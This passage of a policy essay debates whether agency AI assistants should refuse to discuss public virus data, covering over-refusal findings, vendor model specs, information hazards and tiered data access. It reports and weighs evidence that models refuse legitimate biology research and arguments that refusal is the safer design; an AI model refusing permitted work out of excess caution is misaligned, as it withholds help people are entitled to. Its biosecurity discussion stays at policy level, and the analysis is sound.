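The concession also matters less for new data. Agencies already have to check for the mosaic effect before release, so an official who publishes virus sequences today has little excuse for ignoring AI. The decision to publish older data isn't final, but the agency still has the best claim to reopen it.

### A refusal burdens the public more than a capable attacker

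1. People can download the data whatever the assistant does.
2. A capable attacker can work from the download, or use another model.
3. Most members of the public can't analyse the data without help.
4. Therefore a refusal costs honest users more than it costs attackers.

There is some evidence that models refuse the wrong requests. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that models asked directly to carry out a task refused legitimate research more often than requests written to imitate threats. The problem may not be widespread, though. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that most general-access models answered nearly every harmless question, and that the ones overly cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. Those refusals are still a problem for virologists, who routinely work close to such topics.

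The argument depends on capable people having little use for an assistant, which is doubtful. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five cases and noted that no law required the company to act. Use that "could support" weapons development is far from proof that anyone meant harm, but the cases do show that trained scientists found the model worth using for such work.

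A more basic problem is that the argument compares the burden on the two groups without comparing the harm. Refusals could inconvenience a million honest people for every attacker they slow down and still be worthwhile. Take some invented numbers:

- Refusals cost a million people ten minutes each, or about 19 years of human time in total.
- They also reduce the chance of an outbreak that kills a million people by one in a million. On average that saves one life, or perhaps 40 years, so the refusals come out ahead.
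- If they reduce the chance by only one in ten million, they save about 4 years and come out behind.

Whether the assistant should answer depends almost entirely on how much danger its help adds and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The anonymous biologist argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. Fetching a record adds almost no danger, so refusing is a mistake if it burdens the public even slightly. An agency can't decide whether the assistant should help with a laboratory plan by comparing burdens in this way.

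### The public paid for the data

1. Public money paid for the data, so it belongs to the public.
2. Many people can't use the data without help.
3. The agency already offers help to everyone through its assistant.
4. Therefore it should help equally with everything it publishes.

The idea that the public owns government information has a long history among librarians. The National Commission on Libraries and Information Science's *Principles of Public Information* (1995) described public information as "owned by the people, held in trust by their government", and said that only the law could restrict it. The American Library Association includes scientific research in its definition of government information, and its *Government Information* refers to the public's "Right to Know".

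The second premise is easy to underestimate. Anthropic has described how small errors in retrieving biological records can ruin an analysis, such as treating a partial genome as complete, accidentally mixing records from two collections, or confusing the segment names of viruses whose genomes come in several pieces, as influenza's does. A schoolteacher who downloaded the agency's influenza sequences could easily make all three mistakes.

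Unequal help can also widen gaps between scientists. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, complained that researchers outside major centres receive blanket refusals. It expressed particular concern about scientists in Brazil and other countries with unequal access to software, reagents and computing. This is one person's account, but vetting programmes tend to favour people whose institutions can vouch for them.

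But paying for data doesn't entitle people to every service that might be built on it. The agency could lawfully offer no assistant at all. Even ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* treats a considered decision to delay or reject an AI product as a legitimate professional choice. It is hard to see how the public could have a right to AI help with a hazardous dataset if it has no right to AI help at all.

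So the strict version of the argument fails, but a weaker version holds. Once an agency offers help to everyone, it should have a reason for refusing help with particular data, and should reduce the effect of the refusal where it can. The ALA advises libraries to ask vendors how their moderation works and whether the library can control it, to keep predictable ways to search alongside AI ones, and to give users a clear path to human help. An agency whose assistant won't compare two influenza seasons could likewise direct the schoolteacher to a member of staff who will.

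### A power to refuse can serve political ends

1. "Safety" and "sensitivity" are vague grounds, and outsiders can rarely check them.
2. Officials have stretched such grounds before.
3. Changing what an assistant will discuss is cheap and hard to notice.
4. Therefore agencies shouldn't have a power to refuse on safety grounds.

The best precedent is the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*, which Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued in October 1986, a year after NSDD-189. According to College & Research Libraries News, it let agencies restrict unclassified information whose disclosure could harm national security or "other federal government interests", including economic, financial and agricultural information.

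Two weeks later a Pentagon official, Diane Fountaine, told a convention of database companies that the government was certain to protect information. Physics Today (1987) quoted her as saying, "The question is, where will the controls be applied?" Jack Simpson, whose company ran the LEXIS and NEXIS databases, recalled that members asked how they could possibly police their customers. Physics Today later reported that the policy seemed aimed at making such companies turn away users who might pass sensitive information to foreigners. Some of the databases held little more than summaries of published scientific papers. The government apparently wanted private companies to refuse to help people find science that anyone could read in a library, which is close to what critics fear from AI vendors.

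Frank Carlucci, a later national security adviser, abandoned the new category, and Congress gave a civilian agency authority over standards for access to unclassified data, according to The Scientist's *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*. The idea returned after the September 2001 attacks, when White House memos asked agencies to review how they protected "sensitive but unclassified" information. Open-government advocates objected in Center for Effective Government's *Whitehouse Memo Orders Review of Information Procedures* that the memos never defined "sensitive". The ALA also complained that the government was restricting information on "ostensible grounds" of security and, more recently, on what looked like ideological grounds.

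People still suspect political interference at the agencies that now run assistants. In *Warnock Letter to Sec. Kennedy about CDC comms re hantavirus* (Warnock, 2026), Senator Raphael Warnock and other signatories urged the health secretary to let CDC's experts speak freely during a hantavirus outbreak in May 2026, citing reports that political appointees had been muzzling the agency's communications. The letter is not evidence that the reports were true, and it doesn't mention chatbots. But an appointee who wanted to limit what CDC told the public about an outbreak would have an obvious reason to influence the instructions given to its assistant.

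Opponents can reply that this argument would also count against classification, which officials can abuse too but which the scientists who fought for NSDD-189 accepted. They can add that nobody needs a chatbot to suppress data, as the page removals of 2025 showed. But those removals were easy to see, and a court reversed them. A new line in a system prompt could stop the assistant from answering while leaving every file in place, and users might mistake the missing answers for a technical fault.

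The argument is therefore persuasive against refusals on secret or undefined grounds, but much less so against a narrow rule that the agency publishes and lets people appeal. Banning all refusals wouldn't keep politics out of the assistant, because officials could still decide which datasets it can search.

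## The case that a model may decline to help with data that stays public

People who defend refusals usually agree that the public should have access to the data. They claim that publishing a fact doesn't oblige the publisher, or anyone else, to explain it, combine it with other facts or apply it for everyone who asks. For example, a librarian can decline to help a borrower find the chapters of a chemistry textbook that are most useful for making a poison, even though the library will still lend that person the book.

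The claim is fairly safe legally, because no open data statute plainly entitles anyone to analysis. But having no duty to help isn't a reason to refuse. An agency has no clear duty to explain its rainfall tables, yet it would be odd for its assistant to decline to explain them. Defenders of the claim therefore need to show that help with some public data can cause harm that the data alone would not.

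### Why public information can still be hazardous

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* can arise without such details, because learning that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to start working on it.

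The *attention hazard* matters most here. Someone creates it by pointing to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one already in the open literature. A person who wants to do harm has many possible methods and must search for the effective ones. Anyone who narrows that search helps them, even without revealing anything new. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no more damage.

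Defenders of refusal can therefore answer the argument that the agency has already weighed the risk. A public archive presents dangerous and harmless sequences in the same way. An assistant that told a user which records were the most worrying, and why, would produce a ranking. Even if officials approved every record, nobody approved that ranking, which didn't exist until the user asked for it.

Bostrom wrote long before modern chatbots, and none of his categories quite describes one. The nearest is probably the *information infrastructure misuse hazard*, in which a system works as its designers intended but helps someone with a harmful purpose. He was thinking of the personal data held by companies such as Google, which a future dictator could search for enemies. The definition would also cover an assistant that explains any public record to anyone, but it is broad enough to cover a good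 library as well.

Parts of the same paper count against refusals. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

If an agency's assistant will discuss every influenza collection on the website except one, users can infer which collection somebody considers dangerous, and they can still download it. The refusal then creates an attention hazard of its own. A vendor can reduce this hazard by having the assistant refuse a much broader range of questions, so that no single refusal reveals much, but this will block many more harmless questions.

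Bostrom also observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders. An AI company that decides which biologists deserve fuller answers gains a little of the same power, whatever its motives. Bostrom described a *norm hazard* as well, in which people may take norms of truthful reporting less seriously if they see others make convenient exceptions. This risk is especially serious for a science agency, which depends on the public believing that it will explain what it knows.

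He didn't try to estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of open information, and he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. His account shows that a refusal about public data can make sense, but it isn't enough to judge whether a particular refusal is justified.

### Help that a website can't give

Bostrom was mostly concerned with what people learn, whereas AI companies put more weight on what an assistant does for its user. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares the company's models with the internet, which is full of contradictory and misleading information and can't answer questions when someone gets stuck partway through an unfamiliar procedure. A capable assistant might direct that person to reliable sources, process their data on the spot and supply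 tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. On this view, the danger comes from the assistant's skilled labour, and it makes little difference that the data is public.

According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, is especially concerned that chatbots can combine scientific guidance with strategic planning. He wants AI companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, was more sceptical about what beginners could do. He compared viruses to complex machines and asked whether an amateur could take apart a Swiss watch and reassemble it.

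But Palacios also thought AI could become far more dangerous in the hands of people with technical expertise. If so, the people best able to use a downloaded file may also gain most from AI help with it. Anthropic's own trials, which compared written plans by people with and without its model, provide only partial evidence of how much such people gain.

The argument from skilled labour is strongest for a laboratory plan, where the assistant would do most of the work, and weakest for fetching a record.

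### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written about public information

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, including how they should handle information that people could find elsewhere. Neither company treats public availability as enough to decide whether a model should help.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks the model to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of an answer. One of the eight considerations it lists is whether the model's help makes any difference, which it may not if the information is freely available. Others include how likely and how severe the harm is, and how many people it would affect.

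Anthropic suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its way of answering is a policy that applies to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find, so the model should tell them what not to mix. But some tasks might be so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one user in a million could use the answer to harm others.

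Anthropic doesn't write this as a formula, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

*refuse if p × d × H > (1 − p) × b*

Here *p* is the share of people asking who mean harm, *d* is the chance that the answer enables one of them to cause it, *H* is the harm that person would then cause, and *b* is the answer's value to each of the other users. Public availability lowers *d* but doesn't change the others. For questions about household chemicals, *d* and *H* are both modest, so the model should answer. For questions about a weapon that could kill many people, *H* is so large that the model may be justified in refusing even when *d* is small.

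Much of the dispute about public data is therefore about the size of *d*. If a malicious user could get equally good help elsewhere, *d* would be zero and the refusal would achieve nothing, no matter how terrible the weapon. But the public availability of the underlying records hardly lowers *d* if the assistant's help is better than anything else available.

Anthropic has decided in advance how the model should handle the most dangerous requests. It doesn't want the model to give real help towards weapons capable of mass killing, even when the person asking probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research. Refusing to help create biological weapons is also a "hard constraint", which no customer's instructions can change. Customers must also follow the company's usage policy. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, the version last updated in May 2026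 prohibited synthesising or developing biological and chemical weapons, including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures. The prohibition applies to what the user is doing, regardless of where the information came from.

OpenAI once gave public availability more weight. In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told the assistant to default to providing information that was "generally easy to find online", as quoted in an unofficial copy of a Verge article, *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*.

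The corresponding rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) does not include that line. The assistant must not give detailed, actionable steps towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even in response to historical or informational questions. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the risk. For instance, it may confirm that the US government regulates Ebola as one of its most closely controlled agents.

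OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions a change to this rule, but both mention small edits that OpenAI didn't itemise. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, so it doesn't prove what a given model will do.

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it withholds detail from the general public to prevent misuse by novices. It conceded that its risk assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test, but it didn't think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI has since trained a life-sciences model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions from approved users, as described in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

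One exception in OpenAI's Model Spec supports the view that agency assistants should answer. It lets the assistant translate, summarise or classify restricted material that the user has supplied, because someone who already has the content gains very little from these changes. The assistant may not fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions, and OpenAI may still block requests by other means. The exception wouldn't strictly cover records that an agency's assistant fetches itself, but the same reasoning applies. Anyone can already get the agency's file, so a plain summary of it should add little risk. That reasoning doesn't extend to filling gaps in the file from other sources.

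### Two legal precedents about ease of access

OpenAI's privacy rule goes further than its rule on hazards, because the assistant must not provide private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". The assistant can give out a mayor's office number but not a personal one, and it shouldn't compile employees' home addresses even if the addresses have leaked.

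US law contains a similar idea. In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court protected the "practical obscurity" of personal records that were public in pieces but hard to assemble. Congress applied a comparable idea to safety in a 1999 law that kept data on the worst accidents that could happen at chemical plants off the internet but available in reading rooms.

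Defenders of refusals can fairly cite both as evidence that a government may legitimately care how easily people can get information, as well as whether it is public. The 1999 law is the closer match to a model's refusal, because it left the data open to the public and restricted only the most convenient way to get it.

The match is still imperfect. Practical obscurity protects information that is hard to collect, but anyone can download an open dataset from one place. An assistant's refusal can't restore the obscurity that the agency has given up. At most, it keeps the file hard for non-experts to understand. The burden also falls on different people, since a reading room is most inconvenient for those who live far from it, and a refusal is most inconvenient for those who can't analyse data themselves.

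The more serious difference is authority. Both precedents rested on a statute and a public process. Elected legislators passed the 1999 restriction, and an agency that withholds records under FOIA has to name an exemption and defend it if the requester sues.

A vendor's filter has no such basis. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and according to its release notes, a September 2025 revision drew on public input, which is more consultation than most companies offer. But the company ran that process on its own terms, and someone who thinks a filter is wrong about an agency's dataset can't ask a court to make the vendor justify it under FOIA. The precedents therefore support the view that somebody may make public data harder to use, but not that a contractor may decide to do so.

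### When the vendor's model speaks for an agency

A company is generally free to decide what its own product will do. If Anthropic's consumer chatbot won't discuss a virus, the user can try a competitor, and nobody will mistake the refusal for government policy. But the public didn't choose the vendor of an agency's assistant, and people will reasonably take what the assistant tells them as coming from the agency.

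This weakens the argument from complicity, which is one of the better arguments for refusing. Anthropic's constitution discusses a request for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases at home, and says that a model providing them without hesitation "isn't in line with its character", even if the user could find them elsewhere. A decent person might refuse to help with something harmful even when the refusal changes nothing, and a company could want its product to behave the same way. But an agency that has published a dataset can't avoid complicity by having its chatbot decline to discuss it. If officials believe the data is too dangerous to explain, they should also worry about offering it for download.

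The vendor may also weigh harms that an agency shouldn't. Anthropic tells its model to consider reputational, legal, political and financial harm to the company, though it adds that the model shouldn't favor the company's interests when deciding how to help people. Weighing such harm is sensible for a private business, but a vendor's fear of bad publicity is a poor reason to give a citizen less help with public health data.

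OpenAI has gone further by training a model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a consumer product, that may be a proportionate way to avoid restricting everyone. But if an agency's assistant worked the same way, a company's private suspicion about someone could determine how much help they got from their own government, and they might never find out.

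Still, it would be strange if a vendor lost all freedom to refuse as soon as a public body became its customer. An agency can't expect a laboratory it hires to carry out any experiment it requests. The agency also knows an AI vendor's published terms when it signs the contract. Some limits also protect the public from the agency. Anthropic lets organisations that deploy its models restrict what the models discuss, but it tells the models not to follow such instructions if that means withholding information from users in ways that damage their interests. That rule might stop a political appointee from using the assistant to hide an outbreak, although nobody should rely on a model to notice the attempt.

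A vendor that holds to its limits may lose the customer. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) recorded that in February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about what the government could do with a model, not about public data, but it shows that a company can keep its freedom to refuse and lose business as a result.

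A vendor's freedom to refuse requests to an agency assistant is easiest to defend when the model would have to contribute dangerous expertise of its own, as with the laboratory plan. Alexandra Sanderford, one of Anthropic's safety leaders, said in the report relayed by Ynetnews that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". A company can reasonably make that choice for itself, but it has a much weaker claim to make it for an agency whose job includes explaining influenza to schoolteachers.

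Anthropic wants its model to tell users what it can't help with, even when it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI requires more when local law makes the assistant leave out information that its Model Spec would allow. The assistant must then tell the user what type of information is missing and why. An agency could ask its vendor to meet that standard for every refusal about the agency's own data. The schoolteacher would then see that the limit was the vendor's, and could follow a link to the file.

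## The case for restricting the dataset instead of the model

Anyone who follows such a link gets the whole file, including whatever the assistant declined to discuss. People who hold the third view think this makes little sense. They want the agency either to limit access to the file under a published rule that people can appeal, or to let the assistant explain it like anything else on the website.

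Restricting the dataset has some advantages over having the model refuse. It works against every AI model, including any an attacker runs privately, because no model can analyse a file the attacker can't get. Someone with legal authority has to impose the restriction and give a reason. Users can also see it, which isn't always true of a refusal.

But restricting the dataset puts the burden on different people. A virologist can still download the sequences and carry on if an assistant refuses to help, but has to apply for the file and wait if the agency restricts it. The third view is therefore attractive only if the restricted part stays small, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

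### Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues asked governments and research funders to restrict a narrow set of pathogen data and keep almost all other biological data open. They were thinking mainly of specialised models that scientists train on genetic sequences and similar data. Co-author Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the concern wasn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Applying the proposal to agency assistants therefore stretches it somewhat.

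*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by several of the same people, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Under this form of tiered access, only approved users can access more sensitive data.

| Level | Data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
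| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloading |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular project |
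| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance |

From BDL-2 upwards, the levels focus on functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues think cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict these traits reliably from sequences alone. They concede that some models already use only sequences to predict how well a virus will fare, and that they would have to revise the levels if such models became good enough.

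At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. A local or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as those with federal grants, but only for newly created data. If Congress didn't act, NIH could issue a first version itself.

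New influenza sequences would fall under BDL-1 as drafted, because influenza infects animals. Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Pannu, estimates that the proposal would restrict about 1 percent of biological data, which it describes as data connecting sequences to dangerous properties. That description seems to fit the upper levels better than BDL-1. At BDL-1, a schoolteacher might still get the sequences fairly easily, but would probably have to identify themselves.

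The proposal has less formal support than some coverage suggests. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier statement, which Axios reported as an endorsement of the framework. That statement was written after a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. It opposed using AI for purposes such as bioweapons development and called for a system of data access control. Four of the *Science* authors had joined it. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the conference produced 27 such statements, and each needed endorsements from at least 10 percent of attendees. Many researchers therefore support controls on some data in principle, but they haven't voted on the proposal's five levels.

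### Human genomes and rare species

Scientists in other fields already use tiered access. NIH's Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes holds genetic and health data from research participants. Anyone can read descriptions of the studies, but researchers who want individual records must apply, say what they plan to do, and agree to conditions. Committees of NIH staff decide whether to approve each request. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that the *Science* article also cites NIH's All of Us programme and OpenSAFELY, an English system for analysing health records.

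The problem of AI and older data resembles one that NIH faced in 2008. NIH had published averaged genetic results for groups of research participants, assuming that averages couldn't identify anyone. Researchers led by Nils Homer then showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person belonged to a group. Because this new method made the published data more revealing, NIH openly moved the averages behind controlled access. Ten years later, it decided that the risk was low and reopened most of them.

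Conservation agencies and wildlife databases do something similar with the locations of endangered species, because poachers and collectors can use exact coordinates. Under a 1998 law, the US National Park Service can withhold the specific location of endangered, threatened or rare species in parks, even from people who file FOIA requests. The wildlife recording site iNaturalist moves the public map point for many threatened species to a random place within an area roughly 20 kilometres across. The map still shows roughly where the species lives, which is enough for most readers.

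Blurring works less well for viruses. A map point that is 10 kilometres off is still a fair guide to a species' range, but a genetic sequence with some letters changed is wrong. An agency could more sensibly publish the sequences and leave out the laboratory measurements attached to them.

FOIA's personal privacy exemption covers people's genomes, and Congress wrote the rule for park species, but virus data has no equivalent, so an agency that wanted to adopt the data levels for its own collections would probably need a new statute.

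### RAND's study of public maps

After the attacks of September 2001, US agencies removed many maps and databases from their websites because terrorists might use them. Two federal mapping agencies asked the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to assess how attackers could exploit the maps and other location data that federal agencies made public.

Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, surveyed 465 federal programmes and offices, searching more than 5,000 web pages. They picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites such as power plants and dams, and asked whether each would help someone choose a target or plan an attack. They also examined more than 300 non-federal sources, including companies, universities and foreign publishers, to see whether the same information was available elsewhere.

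Fewer than 6 percent of the 629 datasets, or at most 37, looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 percent looked both useful and unique. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) counted four in the second group, and agencies had already withdrawn all of them. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

The researchers deliberately chose the most likely candidates, so the share across all federal map data was presumably lower still. However, the figures depend on their judgement of what attackers need, and they did not rule out that someone could exploit public data.

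The study is good evidence that very little public map data needed restricting, but weaker evidence about biology. Attackers had little use for public maps partly because they could visit a bridge and look at it. Nobody can learn how a virus behaves by looking at it, so a larger share of biological measurements may be available from only one source.

### Running the 2005 guidelines on virus sequences

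RAND recommended that the government adopt a consistent way of making these decisions. The Federal Geographic Data Committee (FGDC), which coordinates mapping data across US agencies, adopted one in June 2005. Its *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) turned RAND's three tests (usefulness, uniqueness, and the balance of costs and benefits) into a 14-step procedure. The guidelines grant no new legal powers. Twenty years later, the National Academies' guide for airports, *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), included a decision tree from them.

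The procedure was meant for maps, but an agency could run it on a collection of influenza sequences with small changes.

Step 1 is to determine whether the organisation originated the data, which includes sponsoring its development. NIH did not originate a sequence that a foreign laboratory sent to GenBank at its own expense, so it would go to step 2, where it would follow any instructions that came with the data and otherwise presume no restrictions. The procedure would end there for much of GenBank.

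Suppose instead that CDC sequenced the viruses itself. It would document its reasoning at step 3. At step 4, it would decide whether the data would help someone select a target or carry out an attack. For biology, the question might become whether the data would help someone choose or make a dangerous virus. Last season's influenza sequences probably wouldn't help much. If CDC answers no, it goes to step 7, "Safeguarding is not justified."

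A cautious official might answer yes. The question at step 5 is whether the information is unique. GenBank exchanges its records daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan, so restricting the American copy would achieve almost nothing, and CDC would still reach step 7.

The outcome is different for new, unpublished measurements of how particular changes affect a virus's behaviour, which could be both useful to an attacker and unique. In Step 6, the agency weighs the security risks of release against benefits such as better vaccines and diagnostic tests. FGDC warns that security advisers may overestimate the risks and are unlikely to consider the full range of alternative sources. It wants agencies to ask the data's users about the benefits as well.

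If publishing the data would do more harm than good, CDC considers in steps 8 to 10 whether it can change the data enough to make it safe and still useful. It might publish the sequences and only summarise the measurements, and would then check the altered version by returning to step 4. If no change is good enough, CDC considers in step 11 whether it has the authority to restrict the data.

Restricting the dataset would be difficult here. After the risk assessment that M-25-05 requires, CDC could leave the dataset out of the federal catalogue. But unless an official can lawfully classify the data or a FOIA exemption applies, CDC would reach step 14, "Safeguarding is not authorized."

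The procedure easily clears the ordinary sequences, and it exposes a gap in the law for the one dataset that CDC would have reason to restrict. None of the procedure's four possible outcomes leaves a file open for anyone to download while an official assistant refuses to discuss it.

### Leaving hazardous data out of training

AI developers can also restrict data by not training their models on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to dual-use biology before training several language models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 10 percent of documents. The resulting models knew much less about the hazardous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Restoring the missing knowledge was also far harder than undoing safeguards added after training.

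However, the models could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool, which is how many agency assistants work. A model with no training in virology might therefore still be able to summarise an agency's influenza records. It would have less knowledge of its own to add, which would make it safer when asked for a laboratory plan but perhaps worse at explaining influenza to a schoolteacher.

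Developers of specialised biological models have tried the same approach. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which works with genomes, left many viral sequences out of the training data, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that leaving out viral proteins weakened performance specifically on viruses, but that the effect doesn't last if the removed data stays available.

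This result supports the third view, because it suggests that a developer's restraint achieves little while the data remains public. But some experts doubt that excluding pathogen data limits models much. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports their argument that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

### Copies that already exist

An agency can't recall data once people have downloaded it. Even NIH's 2008 decision could not affect copies on other people's computers. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, which is presumably why they cover only new data.

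Agency assistants mostly answer questions about collections that are already public. Under the third view, old data stays open and models answer freely about open data, so an assistant should explain all of it. This is consistent, but it offers no protection if modern AI has made some of the old data more dangerous than officials expected.

A related problem is that if an American agency restricts a new dataset, a laboratory in another country may publish an equivalent one. Supporters can reply that functional data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, so fewer places can replace it than can copy a file. But this difficulty only delays replacement, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that their framework will work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

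### Outbreaks

Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia that otherwise praises the proposal, applies the data levels to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and vaccine companies were using the results. Much of that work might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

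Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during outbreaks. But a panel would have had to do so in January 2020, before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was and perhaps before the panel had met. A panel might also be slow, since NIH's access committees for genome data can take months to consider a request.

A rule could avoid the delay by leaving data on any newly discovered human virus open until the board decided otherwise. But the viruses that scientists understand least would then have the weakest controls. That risk seems acceptable given how useful the early coronavirus data was, though the people most worried about engineered viruses might disagree.

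### Restricting too much

Agencies may also restrict more than the rule intends. FGDC noted that some organisations had curtailed access to map data without assessing the risk or the public benefits. Researchers have complained that some of NIH's decisions on genome data seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Vague rules make this worse. In August 2026, SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reported that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that the wording of a new federal policy on pathogen research would cause confusion.

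Bloomfield and colleagues answer part of this well. They want deadlines, appeals and objective categories, such as named virus families and quantities of data. They criticise existing policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, yet their own draft levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They regard the draft as preliminary and would leave the exact definitions to the board, so it is too early to know whether objective definitions are possible, particularly for results like those at issue in the bird flu papers.

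Over-restriction is easier to correct in a dataset than in a model. RAND was able to review 629 datasets and judge how many were both useful to an attacker and unique. Outsiders would find it much harder to do a similar review of an assistant that sometimes leaves information out.

### Federal demand for AI training data

The government also wants more scientific data for AI. In late 2025, the White House announced the Genesis Mission to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets. The upper data levels would restrict functional data, which is especially valuable for this purpose.

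The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because much of the data isn't open now. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes American biological data as highly siloed and proposes managed access partly to make it more usable. A laboratory that would never post its measurements publicly might place them in a trusted research environment, where approved scientists could train models on them. But these environments are expensive, especially with enough computing power for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build one so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

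### Harmless records in combination

The laboratory plan is the hardest case for the third view. Each record the plan draws on could pass every test in the 2005 guidelines, so the agency would have no single dataset to restrict.

FGDC wrote that derived data, which people produce by combining or querying datasets, "present special challenges", and it advised organisations to evaluate the derived data separately. An agency can do that for a new table before publishing it, but not for every answer an assistant might give.

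Supporters can reply that restricting functional data would withhold what such a plan needs most. This may be true of designing a new virus, but it is less true of working with a known one, where a beginner mainly lacks skill that the model could supply. Someone who strictly held that only the data should be restricted would have to let the assistant write the plan. Most supporters would probably make an exception, and they would then need rules for what the model withholds as well as for the data.

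## Whether an assistant adds danger to data that is already public

The three views differ partly over how much danger an assistant adds to what people can already do with public files and a search engine. Researchers have tested this experimentally since 2023, mostly in biology, and the results depend heavily on whether participants wrote plans, answered test questions or worked in a laboratory.

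### Measuring what an assistant adds

Marginal risk is the difference between two chances:

*marginal risk = chance of harm with public data and the assistant − chance of harm with public data and ordinary search*

The danger an assistant adds can be close to zero if a search would turn up the same information, or even negative if the assistant confidently gives people wrong guidance.

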